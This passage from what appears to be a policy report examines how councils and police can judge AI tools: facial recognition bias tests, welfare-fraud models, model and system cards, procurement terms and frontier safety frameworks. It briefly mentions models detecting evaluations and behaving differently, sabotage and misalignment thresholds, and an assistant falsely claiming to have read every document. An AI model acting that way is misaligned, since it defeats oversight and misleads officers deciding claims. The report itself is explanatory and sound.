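The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office summary says the software has a more than 99% chance of finding the right photograph at the police's setting, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, based on the laboratory's figures. It also says that the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Those circumstances include every threshold in the table at or below 0.85, although the laboratory considered the differences at 0.85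 too small to be significant.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, did not learn of the bias until late November 2025, some 20 months after the Home Office did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. Even a thorough test may do little for accountability if the people who commissioned it decide when others can see the results.

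The official defence was that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every potential match. The laboratory had not tested that safeguard. Police inspectors later found weaknesses in it, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's reporting. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on matches. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake.

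### The replacement, and what no errors can prove

The Home Office chose software from a third company, Idemia, to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the same kinds of search on the same recruits. Idemia's scores use a different scale. Every correct match scored at least 3981 and no wrong match scored above 3051, so at any threshold from 3052 to 3981 the software made no mistakes about any of the recruits.

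The new software is an improvement. Even when the evaluators lowered the threshold until 2% of searches gave a false positive, the rates were 1.5% for white recruits and 2.4% for Black recruits, far closer together than with the old software. But the test included only 60 Black women, too few for an absence of false positives to rule out a substantial error rate.

After n independent searches without an error, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below roughly 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of getting no errors in n searches is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 searches without an error, the upper limit is therefore about 1%. To show that a group's rate is below 0.04%, the figure for white recruits under the old software, an evaluator would need 3 divided by 0.0004, or about 7,500 error-free searches in that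 group alone.

The recruits averaged about ten searches each, so the 60 Black women probably accounted for around 600 searches. The upper limit for them is then about 0.5%, more than 12 times the 0.04% benchmark. Even that limit is optimistic, because ten photographs of one woman are not ten independent trials. If the software tends to confuse her with somebody else, it may do so repeatedly, and if it doesn't, the nine extra photographs add little information about other women.

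A small test can also miss a difference between groups even when it finds errors. Suppose software wrongly matches 0.1% of white people and 0.3% of Black people. In 1,000 searches for each group, an evaluator would expect one error for white people and three for Black people, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The evaluator would need about 8,000 searches per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this threefold difference at the usual level of significance.

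Under the laboratory's criteria, a system counts as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. This favors the supplier, especially when the test is small, because a small test is more likely to miss a real difference. For example, with the Idemia threshold set to 2010, the false positive rate was 6.6% for Black recruits and 3.5% for white recruits. The difference between ethnic groups was not statistically significant, but it would matter if it were real. A sounder approach would be to decide the largest acceptable gap beforehand, then run a test big enough to rule out anything larger.

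Conditions in use will also be harder than in the test. The national database holds about 100 times as many photographs as the test used, and Mansfield calculated that rare false matches increase roughly in proportion to the number of faces searched. A database of 19 million people will probably contain some closer lookalikes than a set of 180,000 images, so the range of thresholds without errors could shrink or disappear. Poor photographs could also narrow that range by lowering the scores of correct matches. The US National Academies warn that accuracy drops sharply when photographs are not taken in standard conditions with the subject's cooperation.

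The Home Office described the software more confidently over time, even though the evidence did not change. In December 2025 its second *Summary* (2025), on the Idemia test, said that the software had settings with "no significant demographic variation" and promised to monitor it in use. By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) was calling the department's new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The same announcement promised a law requiring independent bias tests, and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force that broke the rules. It did not specify a measure, threshold or minimum number of people for the tests. Forces will be able to start using the new software in 2027.

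The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, although version 5.9 was available. In *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Biometric Update reports Cognitec's claim that upgrades since version 5.5 had significantly reduced bias. The Home Office already had the photographs needed to test that claim.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had a different experience with Smart Check, a model meant to flag welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project, and MIT Technology Review described it in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims,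 and left out nationality, sex and age.

Leaving these out did not prevent bias. In tests on past cases, the first version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers changed how much weight each training case carried, which brought the error rates much closer together. The city also paid for an outside review and consulted a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

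In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications for three months. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, so the city dropped it.

The correction had worked on old cases but failed on new applicants because they were too different. Some of the reversal may also have been chance, since a short pilot produces few errors to compare. Either way, the city could not promise that the model was fair, and there was no gain in accuracy to justify the risk. The choice would have been much harder if Smart Check had found more wrong claims than caseworkers while treating women slightly worse.

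### Missing data, small groups and language models

The National Physical Laboratory was able to ask its recruits for their ethnicity, but a council testing a benefits tool needs people with real claims and may not have recorded their ethnicity. It could invite past claimants to complete a voluntary survey and keep the answers from the officers who decide claims. The people who reply may not be typical of all claimants, however.

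Guessing ethnicity from names is cheaper but tends to understate bias. Suppose the true false positive rates are 2% in one group and 6% in another of the same size, and guessing puts a fifth of each group in the other. The council will measure rates of 2.8% and 5.2%, a gap of 2.4 percentage points when the true gap is four.

Live use may produce too few errors to compare between groups. Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial at London railway stations and had one false match, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). That error rate is impressively low, but a single error is not enough to compare groups. Forces with the same software and settings could combine their results. Evaluators can also compare scores, which every search produces even when there is no error. If the wrong matches for Black women consistently score closer to the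 threshold than those for white men, that is a warning well before the first false alert.

Testing below the normal threshold similarly brings out differences, provided the results are published in full. The laboratory tested another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, at thresholds of 50, 55 and 63. The police summary, Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, reports no significant differences at 55 and 63 but gives no result for 50, the setting most likely to reveal a problem.

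Broad categories can hide large differences. With Cognitec's software at 0.80, the 5.5% rate for Black recruits combined 9.9% for women with 0.4% for men, and a test that reported only ethnicity would have missed that gap. But dividing people more finely leaves fewer in each group. Three ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 24 combinations, and the laboratory had about 16 recruits for each. It left people of mixed or other ethnicity out of its comparisons. Testing many combinations also makes false alarms more likely. If an evaluator makes 24 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 71%.

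One way to test a language model's file summaries for bias is to change a single detail in the file, such as the person's sex, and compare the results. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics did this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), using the real case notes of 617 people receiving social care. Google's Gemma model described men's health problems in more serious terms than women's when the notes were otherwise identical. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A council using Gemma might have given women less care without any officer noticing a mistake.

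An evaluator also has to run the unchanged file several times to measure the kind of variation that Yorke found between identical runs. A difference between the original and swapped versions suggests bias only if it is larger than that variation. Swapping details cannot reveal every kind of unfairness, however. A model might treat files the same when only the swapped details differ, and still do worse with the files of recent migrants, which may include translated letters and unfamiliar job titles. To detect this, the council would need to compare summaries with the full files for each group and count the important facts that the model left out.

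## What model cards and other supplier documents tell a deployer

Trials on local cases take time, staff and data that a small council may not have. The developer has usually run its own tests and describes them in documents that come with the product. Two of the best-known formats are the datasheet, which describes a dataset, and the model card, which describes a trained model. Researchers at Microsoft, Google and several universities proposed both in 2018.

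### Datasheets and model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Its datasheet is a list of questions in seven groups, covering why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected, how it was cleaned and labelled, what it is suitable for, how it is distributed and who maintains it.

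Two of these questions, what label each record carries and what period the data comes from, would expose the main flaw in the imaginary homelessness tool. If the supplier answered "the officer's finding on vulnerability" and "2009 to 2019", a housing lawyer would see that many of the findings predate *Hotak* and apply the wrong test.

A third question is what information is missing from individual records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the datasheet also explain how the developer filled such gaps. This affects applicants who have never sought treatment, because a tool that codes a blank medical history as "no admissions" will assess them differently from one that codes it as "unknown".

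A few months later, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed model cards, records of one or two pages with nine sections. Most sections are relevant to either suitability or reliability, but each leaves the deployer with something to find out.

| Section | What the developer records | What it helps a deployer judge | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence | Which version the results describe | Whether the supplier's product uses that version |
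| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid | Suitability | Whether the planned use matches the legal test |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect results | Reliability: for whom and when | Factors peculiar to the deployer's area |
| Metrics | Measures of error, thresholds, uncertainty | Reliability: which mistakes the developer counted | Which mistakes do most harm in this use |
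| Evaluation data | The test cases and the reasons for choosing them | Reliability: how far the results might carry over | How the tool does on the deployer's own cases |
| Training data | The examples the model learned from, where the developer can disclose them | Suitability: what the model learned to predict | Often a great deal, because of secrecy |
| Quantitative analyses | Results overall, by group and by combination of groups | Reliability: how often and for whom | Results for groups the developer did not test |
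| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, precautions | Both, in general terms | Whether the precautions work in practice |
| Caveats and recommendations | Known gaps and further tests | What to test next | The answers to those tests |

Mitchell and colleagues suggested adding a slider to digital model cards so that readers could see the results at any threshold. For the software in the Police National Database, a slider would have shown how steeply false positives for Black women rose as the threshold fell.

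"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards, one of which covers a program that scores online comments for "toxicity". Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so a buyer running the old version could not rely on the new version's results. The card warns against using the program to moderate comments without a person involved. It also states that the test sentences were artificial and covered only a small set of very specific comments.

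The papers that proposed datasheets and model cards both acknowledge the documents' limits. "Datasheets for Datasets" (Gebru et al.) says that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains, and that the dataset's creators cannot foresee every use. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (Mitchell et al.) says that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, and that standard formats are unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon.

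When Gebru and colleagues tried out their datasheet questions at two large technology companies, product teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical ones if these formed a separate section. Gebru and colleagues then spread those questions through the datasheet and, on lawyers' advice, replaced questions about compliance with factual ones. A council questioning a supplier would similarly do better to ask what share of the test cases involved people over 65 than whether the tool complies with the Equality Act.

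### The European documents

The EU AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and share part of it with companies that build products on their models. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. The form covers the model's release date, size, architecture, licence, intended uses, training process, types and sources of data, and use of computing power and energy.

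The entries on intended uses and data help somewhat in judging suitability. The form is little help with reliability because it has no entry for how often the model gets a particular job wrong. Information about how the developer looked for bias in its data goes to regulators that ask for it, not to the companies building on the model. The form is not intended for a council that only uses a finished product.

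Article 13 of the EU AI Act gives deployers much more. The developer of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that are complete, correct and clear. They must include:

- the system's intended purpose, and foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- the accuracy that the deployer can expect, the measures behind that figure, and anything known to affect it;
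- where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups, and details of the input, training and test data;
- the measures for human oversight, including help with interpreting the output;
- changes the developer has planned in advance, necessary maintenance and, where relevant, how to keep logs.

This covers nearly everything in a model card, and the developer has a legal duty to provide it. The words "where appropriate" weaken that duty, because a supplier with no results for disabled claimants could argue that such results were not appropriate. The accuracy figure comes from the supplier's test cases. If those cases carry the wrong label, as in the homelessness example, complete and clear instructions could still report how well the system does the wrong task.

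An English council has no right to these instructions. But a supplier that sells the same product in the EU will have to write them once the postponed duties apply. A council could ask for a copy, which the supplier could provide with almost no extra work.

### What a benefits office could learn from a system card

Developers of the most capable models now publish system cards, which describe a model together with its safeguards. They are far longer than the two pages that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. Suppose a software company offers a council an assistant, built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, that summarises benefit files. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers both this model and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with different safeguards.

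The office could learn from the card's summary that Fable is the version for general use and that the model is strong at knowledge work. It could also learn that Fable's safeguards block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Benefit files contain a lot of medical evidence, so the office would have good reason to check that the safeguards do not interfere with ordinary summaries. The office could not learn from these facts how often a summary of a benefit file leaves out an important doctor's letter.

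The bias tests in these cards need to be read with similar care. The section on bias and integrity in another recent card from Anthropic lists tests of political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The benchmark describes situations involving people from different groups and asks questions such as which of them was forgetful. When the description does not provide the answer, a model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype. The result is useful, but a model could do well on the benchmark and still have the different problem found in Rickman's study of care notes, where a model described women's health needs in milder terms than men's.

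A percentage in a system card may not measure what a buyer expects. In its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported results on tests built from cases that its existing models had handled badly, and warned that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic". The main measure was whether an answer broke OpenAI's content rules, so a summary that gave a claimant the wrong income would pass. The office could not use the figure to estimate how many of its summaries would be wrong, because its own error rate could be higher or lower.

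The entry on training data is usually brief. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the data as publicly available internet material, information from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. The office could not tell from this description whether the model had learned the current Housing Benefit rules or a version from ten years ago. It could find out by asking the model a few dozen questions with known answers.

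Results also depend on settings that the office may not control. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published curves showing how performance changes with "reasoning effort", the amount of thinking the model does before it answers. These curves are more informative than a single score only if the office knows which level its software company has chosen. More effort generally costs more, so the company may not have chosen the level with the best results.

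The card itself can change after publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Two days later it corrected several charts that had the wrong model's name on them, and the effort level at which Fable had done best in one test. The errors were small, but the office should record the date of the card it relied on as well as the version of the model.

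The developer's tests may also fail to predict how a model behaves at work because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that this ability to detect tests, called "evaluation awareness", limits what its results can show. Trials that use the deployer's ordinary files and software contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

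Anthropic and OpenAI supply general-purpose models to customers of every kind, and much of their testing concerns dangers such as cyberattacks, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not testing benefit summaries. The software company that sells the assistant knows that councils will use it on benefit files, so that company is the obvious one to test how well the assistant summarises them.

### How much suppliers publish

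The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It used keyword searches to look for each standard section in 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in October 2022.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
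| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |

Developers mostly explained how they had built a model and left out how well it worked. Only 27% of the evaluation sections contained sentences that the researchers classed as reporting results, so only about one card in 25 had an evaluation section with results in it. Those results were usually overall averages, with no separate figures for different groups. Many of the models were hobby or research projects, so these proportions are a poor guide to what a commercial supplier would give a paying customer.

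The researchers also ran an experiment in which one of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with similar models. The models had not changed, and 40 minutes leaves little time for new tests, so a buyer could easily take a well-written card as evidence that a model was well tested.

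*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers on whether they disclosed each of 100 items. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the drop comes from changes to the index, because the researchers made the test stricter, kept only nine items unchanged and scored a different set of companies. But some developers also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it had used for training.

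Most of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do and what risks they posed, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on those questions can score well from memory. A council's own unpublished files are therefore useful test material, as long as the supplier has not trained on them.

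The index also shows how scattered the information is. For six companies that did not submit reports, the researchers searched public documents themselves and had an AI agent do the same. The agent found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 items per company. A procurement officer with only an afternoon to search will miss more, so it is sensible to require the supplier to put its answers in one document.

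Companies that sell finished products to organisations tend to disclose even less about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 AI agents, systems that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It looked for eight kinds of information about safety, testing and social impact for each agent, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Information was missing for 44% of entries for chat products and 66% for products that automate business tasks, the kind a council would be most likely to buy.

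For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests. Only four agents had their own system card. Nearly all 30 relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so a buyer might receive a thorough card for the model and nothing about the product built on it. This is a serious gap because the product's instructions, tools and memory also affect what it does.

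Business suppliers tended to offer security certificates instead. A certificate such as ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security, not whether its software summarises a file correctly. HubSpot, which sells a tool for building business agents, had hired an outside firm to try to break into its system, but published neither the method nor the results.

Staufer and colleagues used only public information, so an empty entry does not prove that nobody ran a test. They asked the 30 suppliers to check the entries, and only four sent substantive comments. A council with a contract to offer has more influence over a supplier than a researcher does, and may obtain unpublished documents.

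### Trade secrets and contract terms

Suppliers often have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy a method, and a dishonest claimant could exploit a published list of the factors in a fraud score. But a supplier can disclose an error rate without revealing the method or the factors. A supplier that keeps its training data secret, as the manufacturer did in *Bridges*, can still let a buyer measure the software's errors.

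The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers, and IBM disclosed 95 of the 100 items. These results cast doubt on one company's reason for declining to take part, which was that this kind of transparency is inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses.

The most valuable term in a council's contract is the right to test the tool before committing to it. The council should be able to run its own old files through the exact version and settings on offer, see the individual outputs and keep the results. It should check that the standard licence does not forbid testing or publishing the results. The contract should also require the supplier to delete the test files afterwards and never train on them, or the council cannot use them for testing again.

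Audit rights let the council, or an expert bound to secrecy, examine records for information that tests cannot reveal, such as where the training labels came from and which complaints other customers have made. Canada's directive secures such access for federal departments. The contract should also allow the council to show the evidence to a court or regulator, because the council may have to justify a decision years later.

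Notice of changes is harder to arrange. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has two entries for October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 on 9 June and its card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September. A council that began a three-month silent trial of Fable 5 on 9 June would have finished about a week after the Fable 5.1 card was published.

The supplier could agree to keep the tested version running for a fixed period and to give notice before replacing it. The council could keep a few hundred old files as a standard test and run each new version on them, which might take a day. It should compare the results file by file, because overall accuracy can stay about the same while many answers change, as Yorke found. If many results changed, the council would need to repeat the full trial.

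A software company that rents a model from Anthropic or OpenAI cannot promise the council notice that it does not receive itself. Its contract with the council should match its terms with the model supplier, and the council should ask to see those terms.

How much a refusal matters depends on what the supplier withholds. If it withholds its training data but allows thorough tests, the council can learn most of what it needs about reliability, though it may need to ask more about what the model learned to predict. If the supplier has no results for different groups but gives access to the tool, the council can produce them itself. If it provides neither results nor access, the council cannot judge the tool. The council might still buy such a tool to sort incoming post, but it should not buy one to influence decisions about who gets housing or benefits, however good the references are.

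A small council may have little bargaining power, and refusing every inflexible supplier could leave it with no product. Councils can negotiate as a group and require test access in the invitation to bid, so suppliers know the condition before they compete. A supplier is much less likely to agree once the council has signed and moved its files.

### Whether a deployer can rely on the card alone

The best argument for relying on the supplier's documents is that the supplier can run tests too large for any council. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as a model called Sol. It would be wasteful for 300 councils to attempt the same test.

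A small local test can also be worse than none if the council reads too much into it. If the sample contains only ten wrong claims, a good tool could look poor by chance, and the council might reject it for a worse one. The developer's large test is more precise, and the council needs a reason to distrust it.

But OpenAI's 54,000 tasks came from its own work, and a figure that is precise for one setting may not hold in another. For example, outside tests of Epic's hospital tools confirmed the company's figure for its sudden deterioration tool but not for its first sepsis model. A hospital looking only at Epic's figures would have had no reason to trust one more than the other.

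*Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (Habli, Sujan and Lawton, 2024) describes an imaginary hospital that hears a persuasive pitch for a tool to detect deteriorating patients. The supplier has published research showing that the tool matches or beats clinicians, regulators have approved it, and other hospitals have already bought it. Habli and colleagues argue that the hospital should ask whether its own use of the tool will be safe, which none of this evidence can establish. Existing systems identify many deteriorating patients, but staff do not always step up treatment in response. If that is the problem at this hospital, more accurate alerts may not help. The hospital can find this out only by studying its own wards.

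They cite BS 30440, a British standard with an auditable framework for validating healthcare AI, as a basis for asking developers for meaningful assurance. A council could use the same approach with a supplier of benefits software. An independent audit to a known standard would deserve more trust than the supplier's own account, although neither the supplier nor the auditor would have tested the software as the council uses it.

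English law probably allows some reliance on supplier documents. Under the rationality standard, a court might well accept that a reasonable council could trust a detailed card for a tool with little influence on decisions. The council would find it harder to defend relying on a card with no relevant error rates if its officers usually follow the tool's recommendations. For bias, the equality duty remains the council's own, as *Bridges* made clear. Detailed results by group from the supplier would help the council meet that duty, but it would still have to consider whether they applied to its own claimants.

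The two positions are easier to reconcile for particular facts than for the card as a whole. The developer is the best source on what data it used, which version it tested and how well the model resists attack, and a council gains little by checking these again. The card is much weaker evidence of how often the tool will be wrong about local claimants, and it can't show what busy officers will do with the output. A council with money for only one test should give officers real files and the supplier's tool, then count the mistakes that remain in their decisions.

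## The deployment standards of frontier AI developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build many of the most capable AI models. Each has published a frontier safety framework, a policy on the tests and safeguards required before it releases a model. The companies wrote these policies to address disasters, such as an engineered epidemic, and a wrongly refused benefit claim is far below the scale of harm they cover. A council that buys an assistant built on one of these models therefore cannot assume from the policy that the model is safe for its purposes.

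### Harms and thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, deals with "catastrophic" risks, such as threats to human existence. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon. Another concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, most likely inside an AI company. The last concerns AI that can replace top research teams or dramatically speed up their work.

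For now, Anthropic assesses that last capability only in AI research. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation had plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, for a combined ninefold improvement. Progress has doubled if one year brings the 81-fold improvement that would normally take two.

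OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated "High" could make existing ways of causing such harm easier, and one rated "Critical" could create new ways. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the April 2025 document the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

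Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, identifies the capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that the April update merged the subjects of AI research and misalignment.

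The companies test for these capabilities in broadly similar ways. OpenAI runs automated tests on many versions of a model and has experts investigate worrying results. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests, which are meant to alert it before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic says it cannot specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its staff collect evidence and argue a case.

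### Who decides, and what the public sees

A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. For Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, these include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and during the development of a Critical one. Google DeepMind's April update raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

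Company executives make the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve the risk assessment and any release that depends on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect some of the directors. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve it too. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The outside review of Google DeepMind's framework calls its governance section "thin" and says it still relies on internal judgment.

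Anthropic publishes a system card for each major model. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report, which must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The company may remove sensitive details from the public version but must disclose that it has done so. An outside reviewer must examine the full report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that matters to the overall risk. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish criticism of the company.

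### Claude Mythos 5.2 from test to release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its biological tests at length. In these tests, 32 participants worked with the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Of these, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model. Their equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September, was 8.4 days.

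No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the higher weapons threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody has said what result would have reached it. Without a stated limit, outsiders can check Anthropic's reasoning but cannot easily show that the company broke its own rule.

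The decision about AI research was more contentious. In the model's system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second about the direction of the company's research.

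Mowshowitz thinks the model should have counted as well. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. Whether that meets the threshold depends on what METR estimated, because Anthropic does not treat a doubling of researchers' productivity as a doubling of progress.

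As with version 5.1, Anthropic released the model as Fable, for general use, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing legitimate work in biology or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. A council would use Fable. The threshold decisions before its release covered weapons, sabotage and the pace of AI research, and a model could be cleared on all three while regularly leaving doctors' letters out of its summaries.

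### What has become law

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes that the companies' frameworks have been a foundation for legislation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

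Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Act sets no standard for how good a company's safeguards must be. It requires the company to follow its own framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. A company that materially changes its framework must publish its justification within 30 days, so any material weakening of its promises would at least be public.

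New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments made it similar to California's law, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, which requires them to write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before its release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

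These laws have already had some effect on which harms the companies assess. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its voluntary Preparedness Framework. It said it would deal with the risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models, according to Fortune (2025). The EU code lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that developers must always assess. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, OpenAI restored the category, with risk tiers for manipulation alongside those for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

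### Dangerous models and unsound decisions

The frameworks mainly cover whether a model is too dangerous to release, while the duty of sufficient inquiry concerns whether an authority knew enough to make a particular decision, including whether an AI output was a sound basis for it.

| | Frontier safety frameworks | Duty of sufficient inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Is this model, with its safeguards, too dangerous to develop or release? | Did the authority take reasonable steps to get the information this decision needed? |
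| Whose harm counts | The public's, usually in a catastrophe | Whatever matters to the decision, including the effect on one applicant |
| Who judges adequacy | Company executives, with some oversight by the board and outsiders | The authority first, then a judge who asks whether its choice was rational |
| Reasons owed to affected people | None, although anyone can read the published reports | None under the duty itself, but a statute or the rules of fairness often require them |
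| Remedy | None for individuals, though regulators can impose or seek fines under the new laws | A court can quash the decision or declare it unlawful, and the authority may then decide the same way again |

Whether a model is safe to release and whether it is reliable for a particular task are questions that can have opposite answers. A weak model easily passes the safety thresholds because it is no help to someone building a weapon, but the same weakness may make it bad at following a complicated medical history. A very capable model might be excellent at reading benefit files and still be too dangerous for general release. If a council told a judge that Anthropic had cleared Fable under its policy, the council would not have explained why it trusted a particular summary.

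This does not make the frameworks a failure. Anthropic says it also considers risks other than catastrophic ones important, and that it addresses others through its usage policy and its research on social effects. The council would be mistaken to read "safe to release" as "reliable enough for this job".

The subjects do overlap when a model deceives its users or ignores their instructions. Anthropic looks for such behaviour because it could lead to sabotage. A council might worry, more ordinarily, that an assistant will falsely report having read every document in a file and lead an officer to refuse a valid claim.

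### How far the standards bind

A developer can rewrite its own policy, and the most important revisions have loosened the rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated its own plans from the measures it thought the whole industry should take, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It now promises to delay a model that passes the AI research threshold only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. In a close race where some companies are careless, which is more likely, Anthropic may pause but does not have to.

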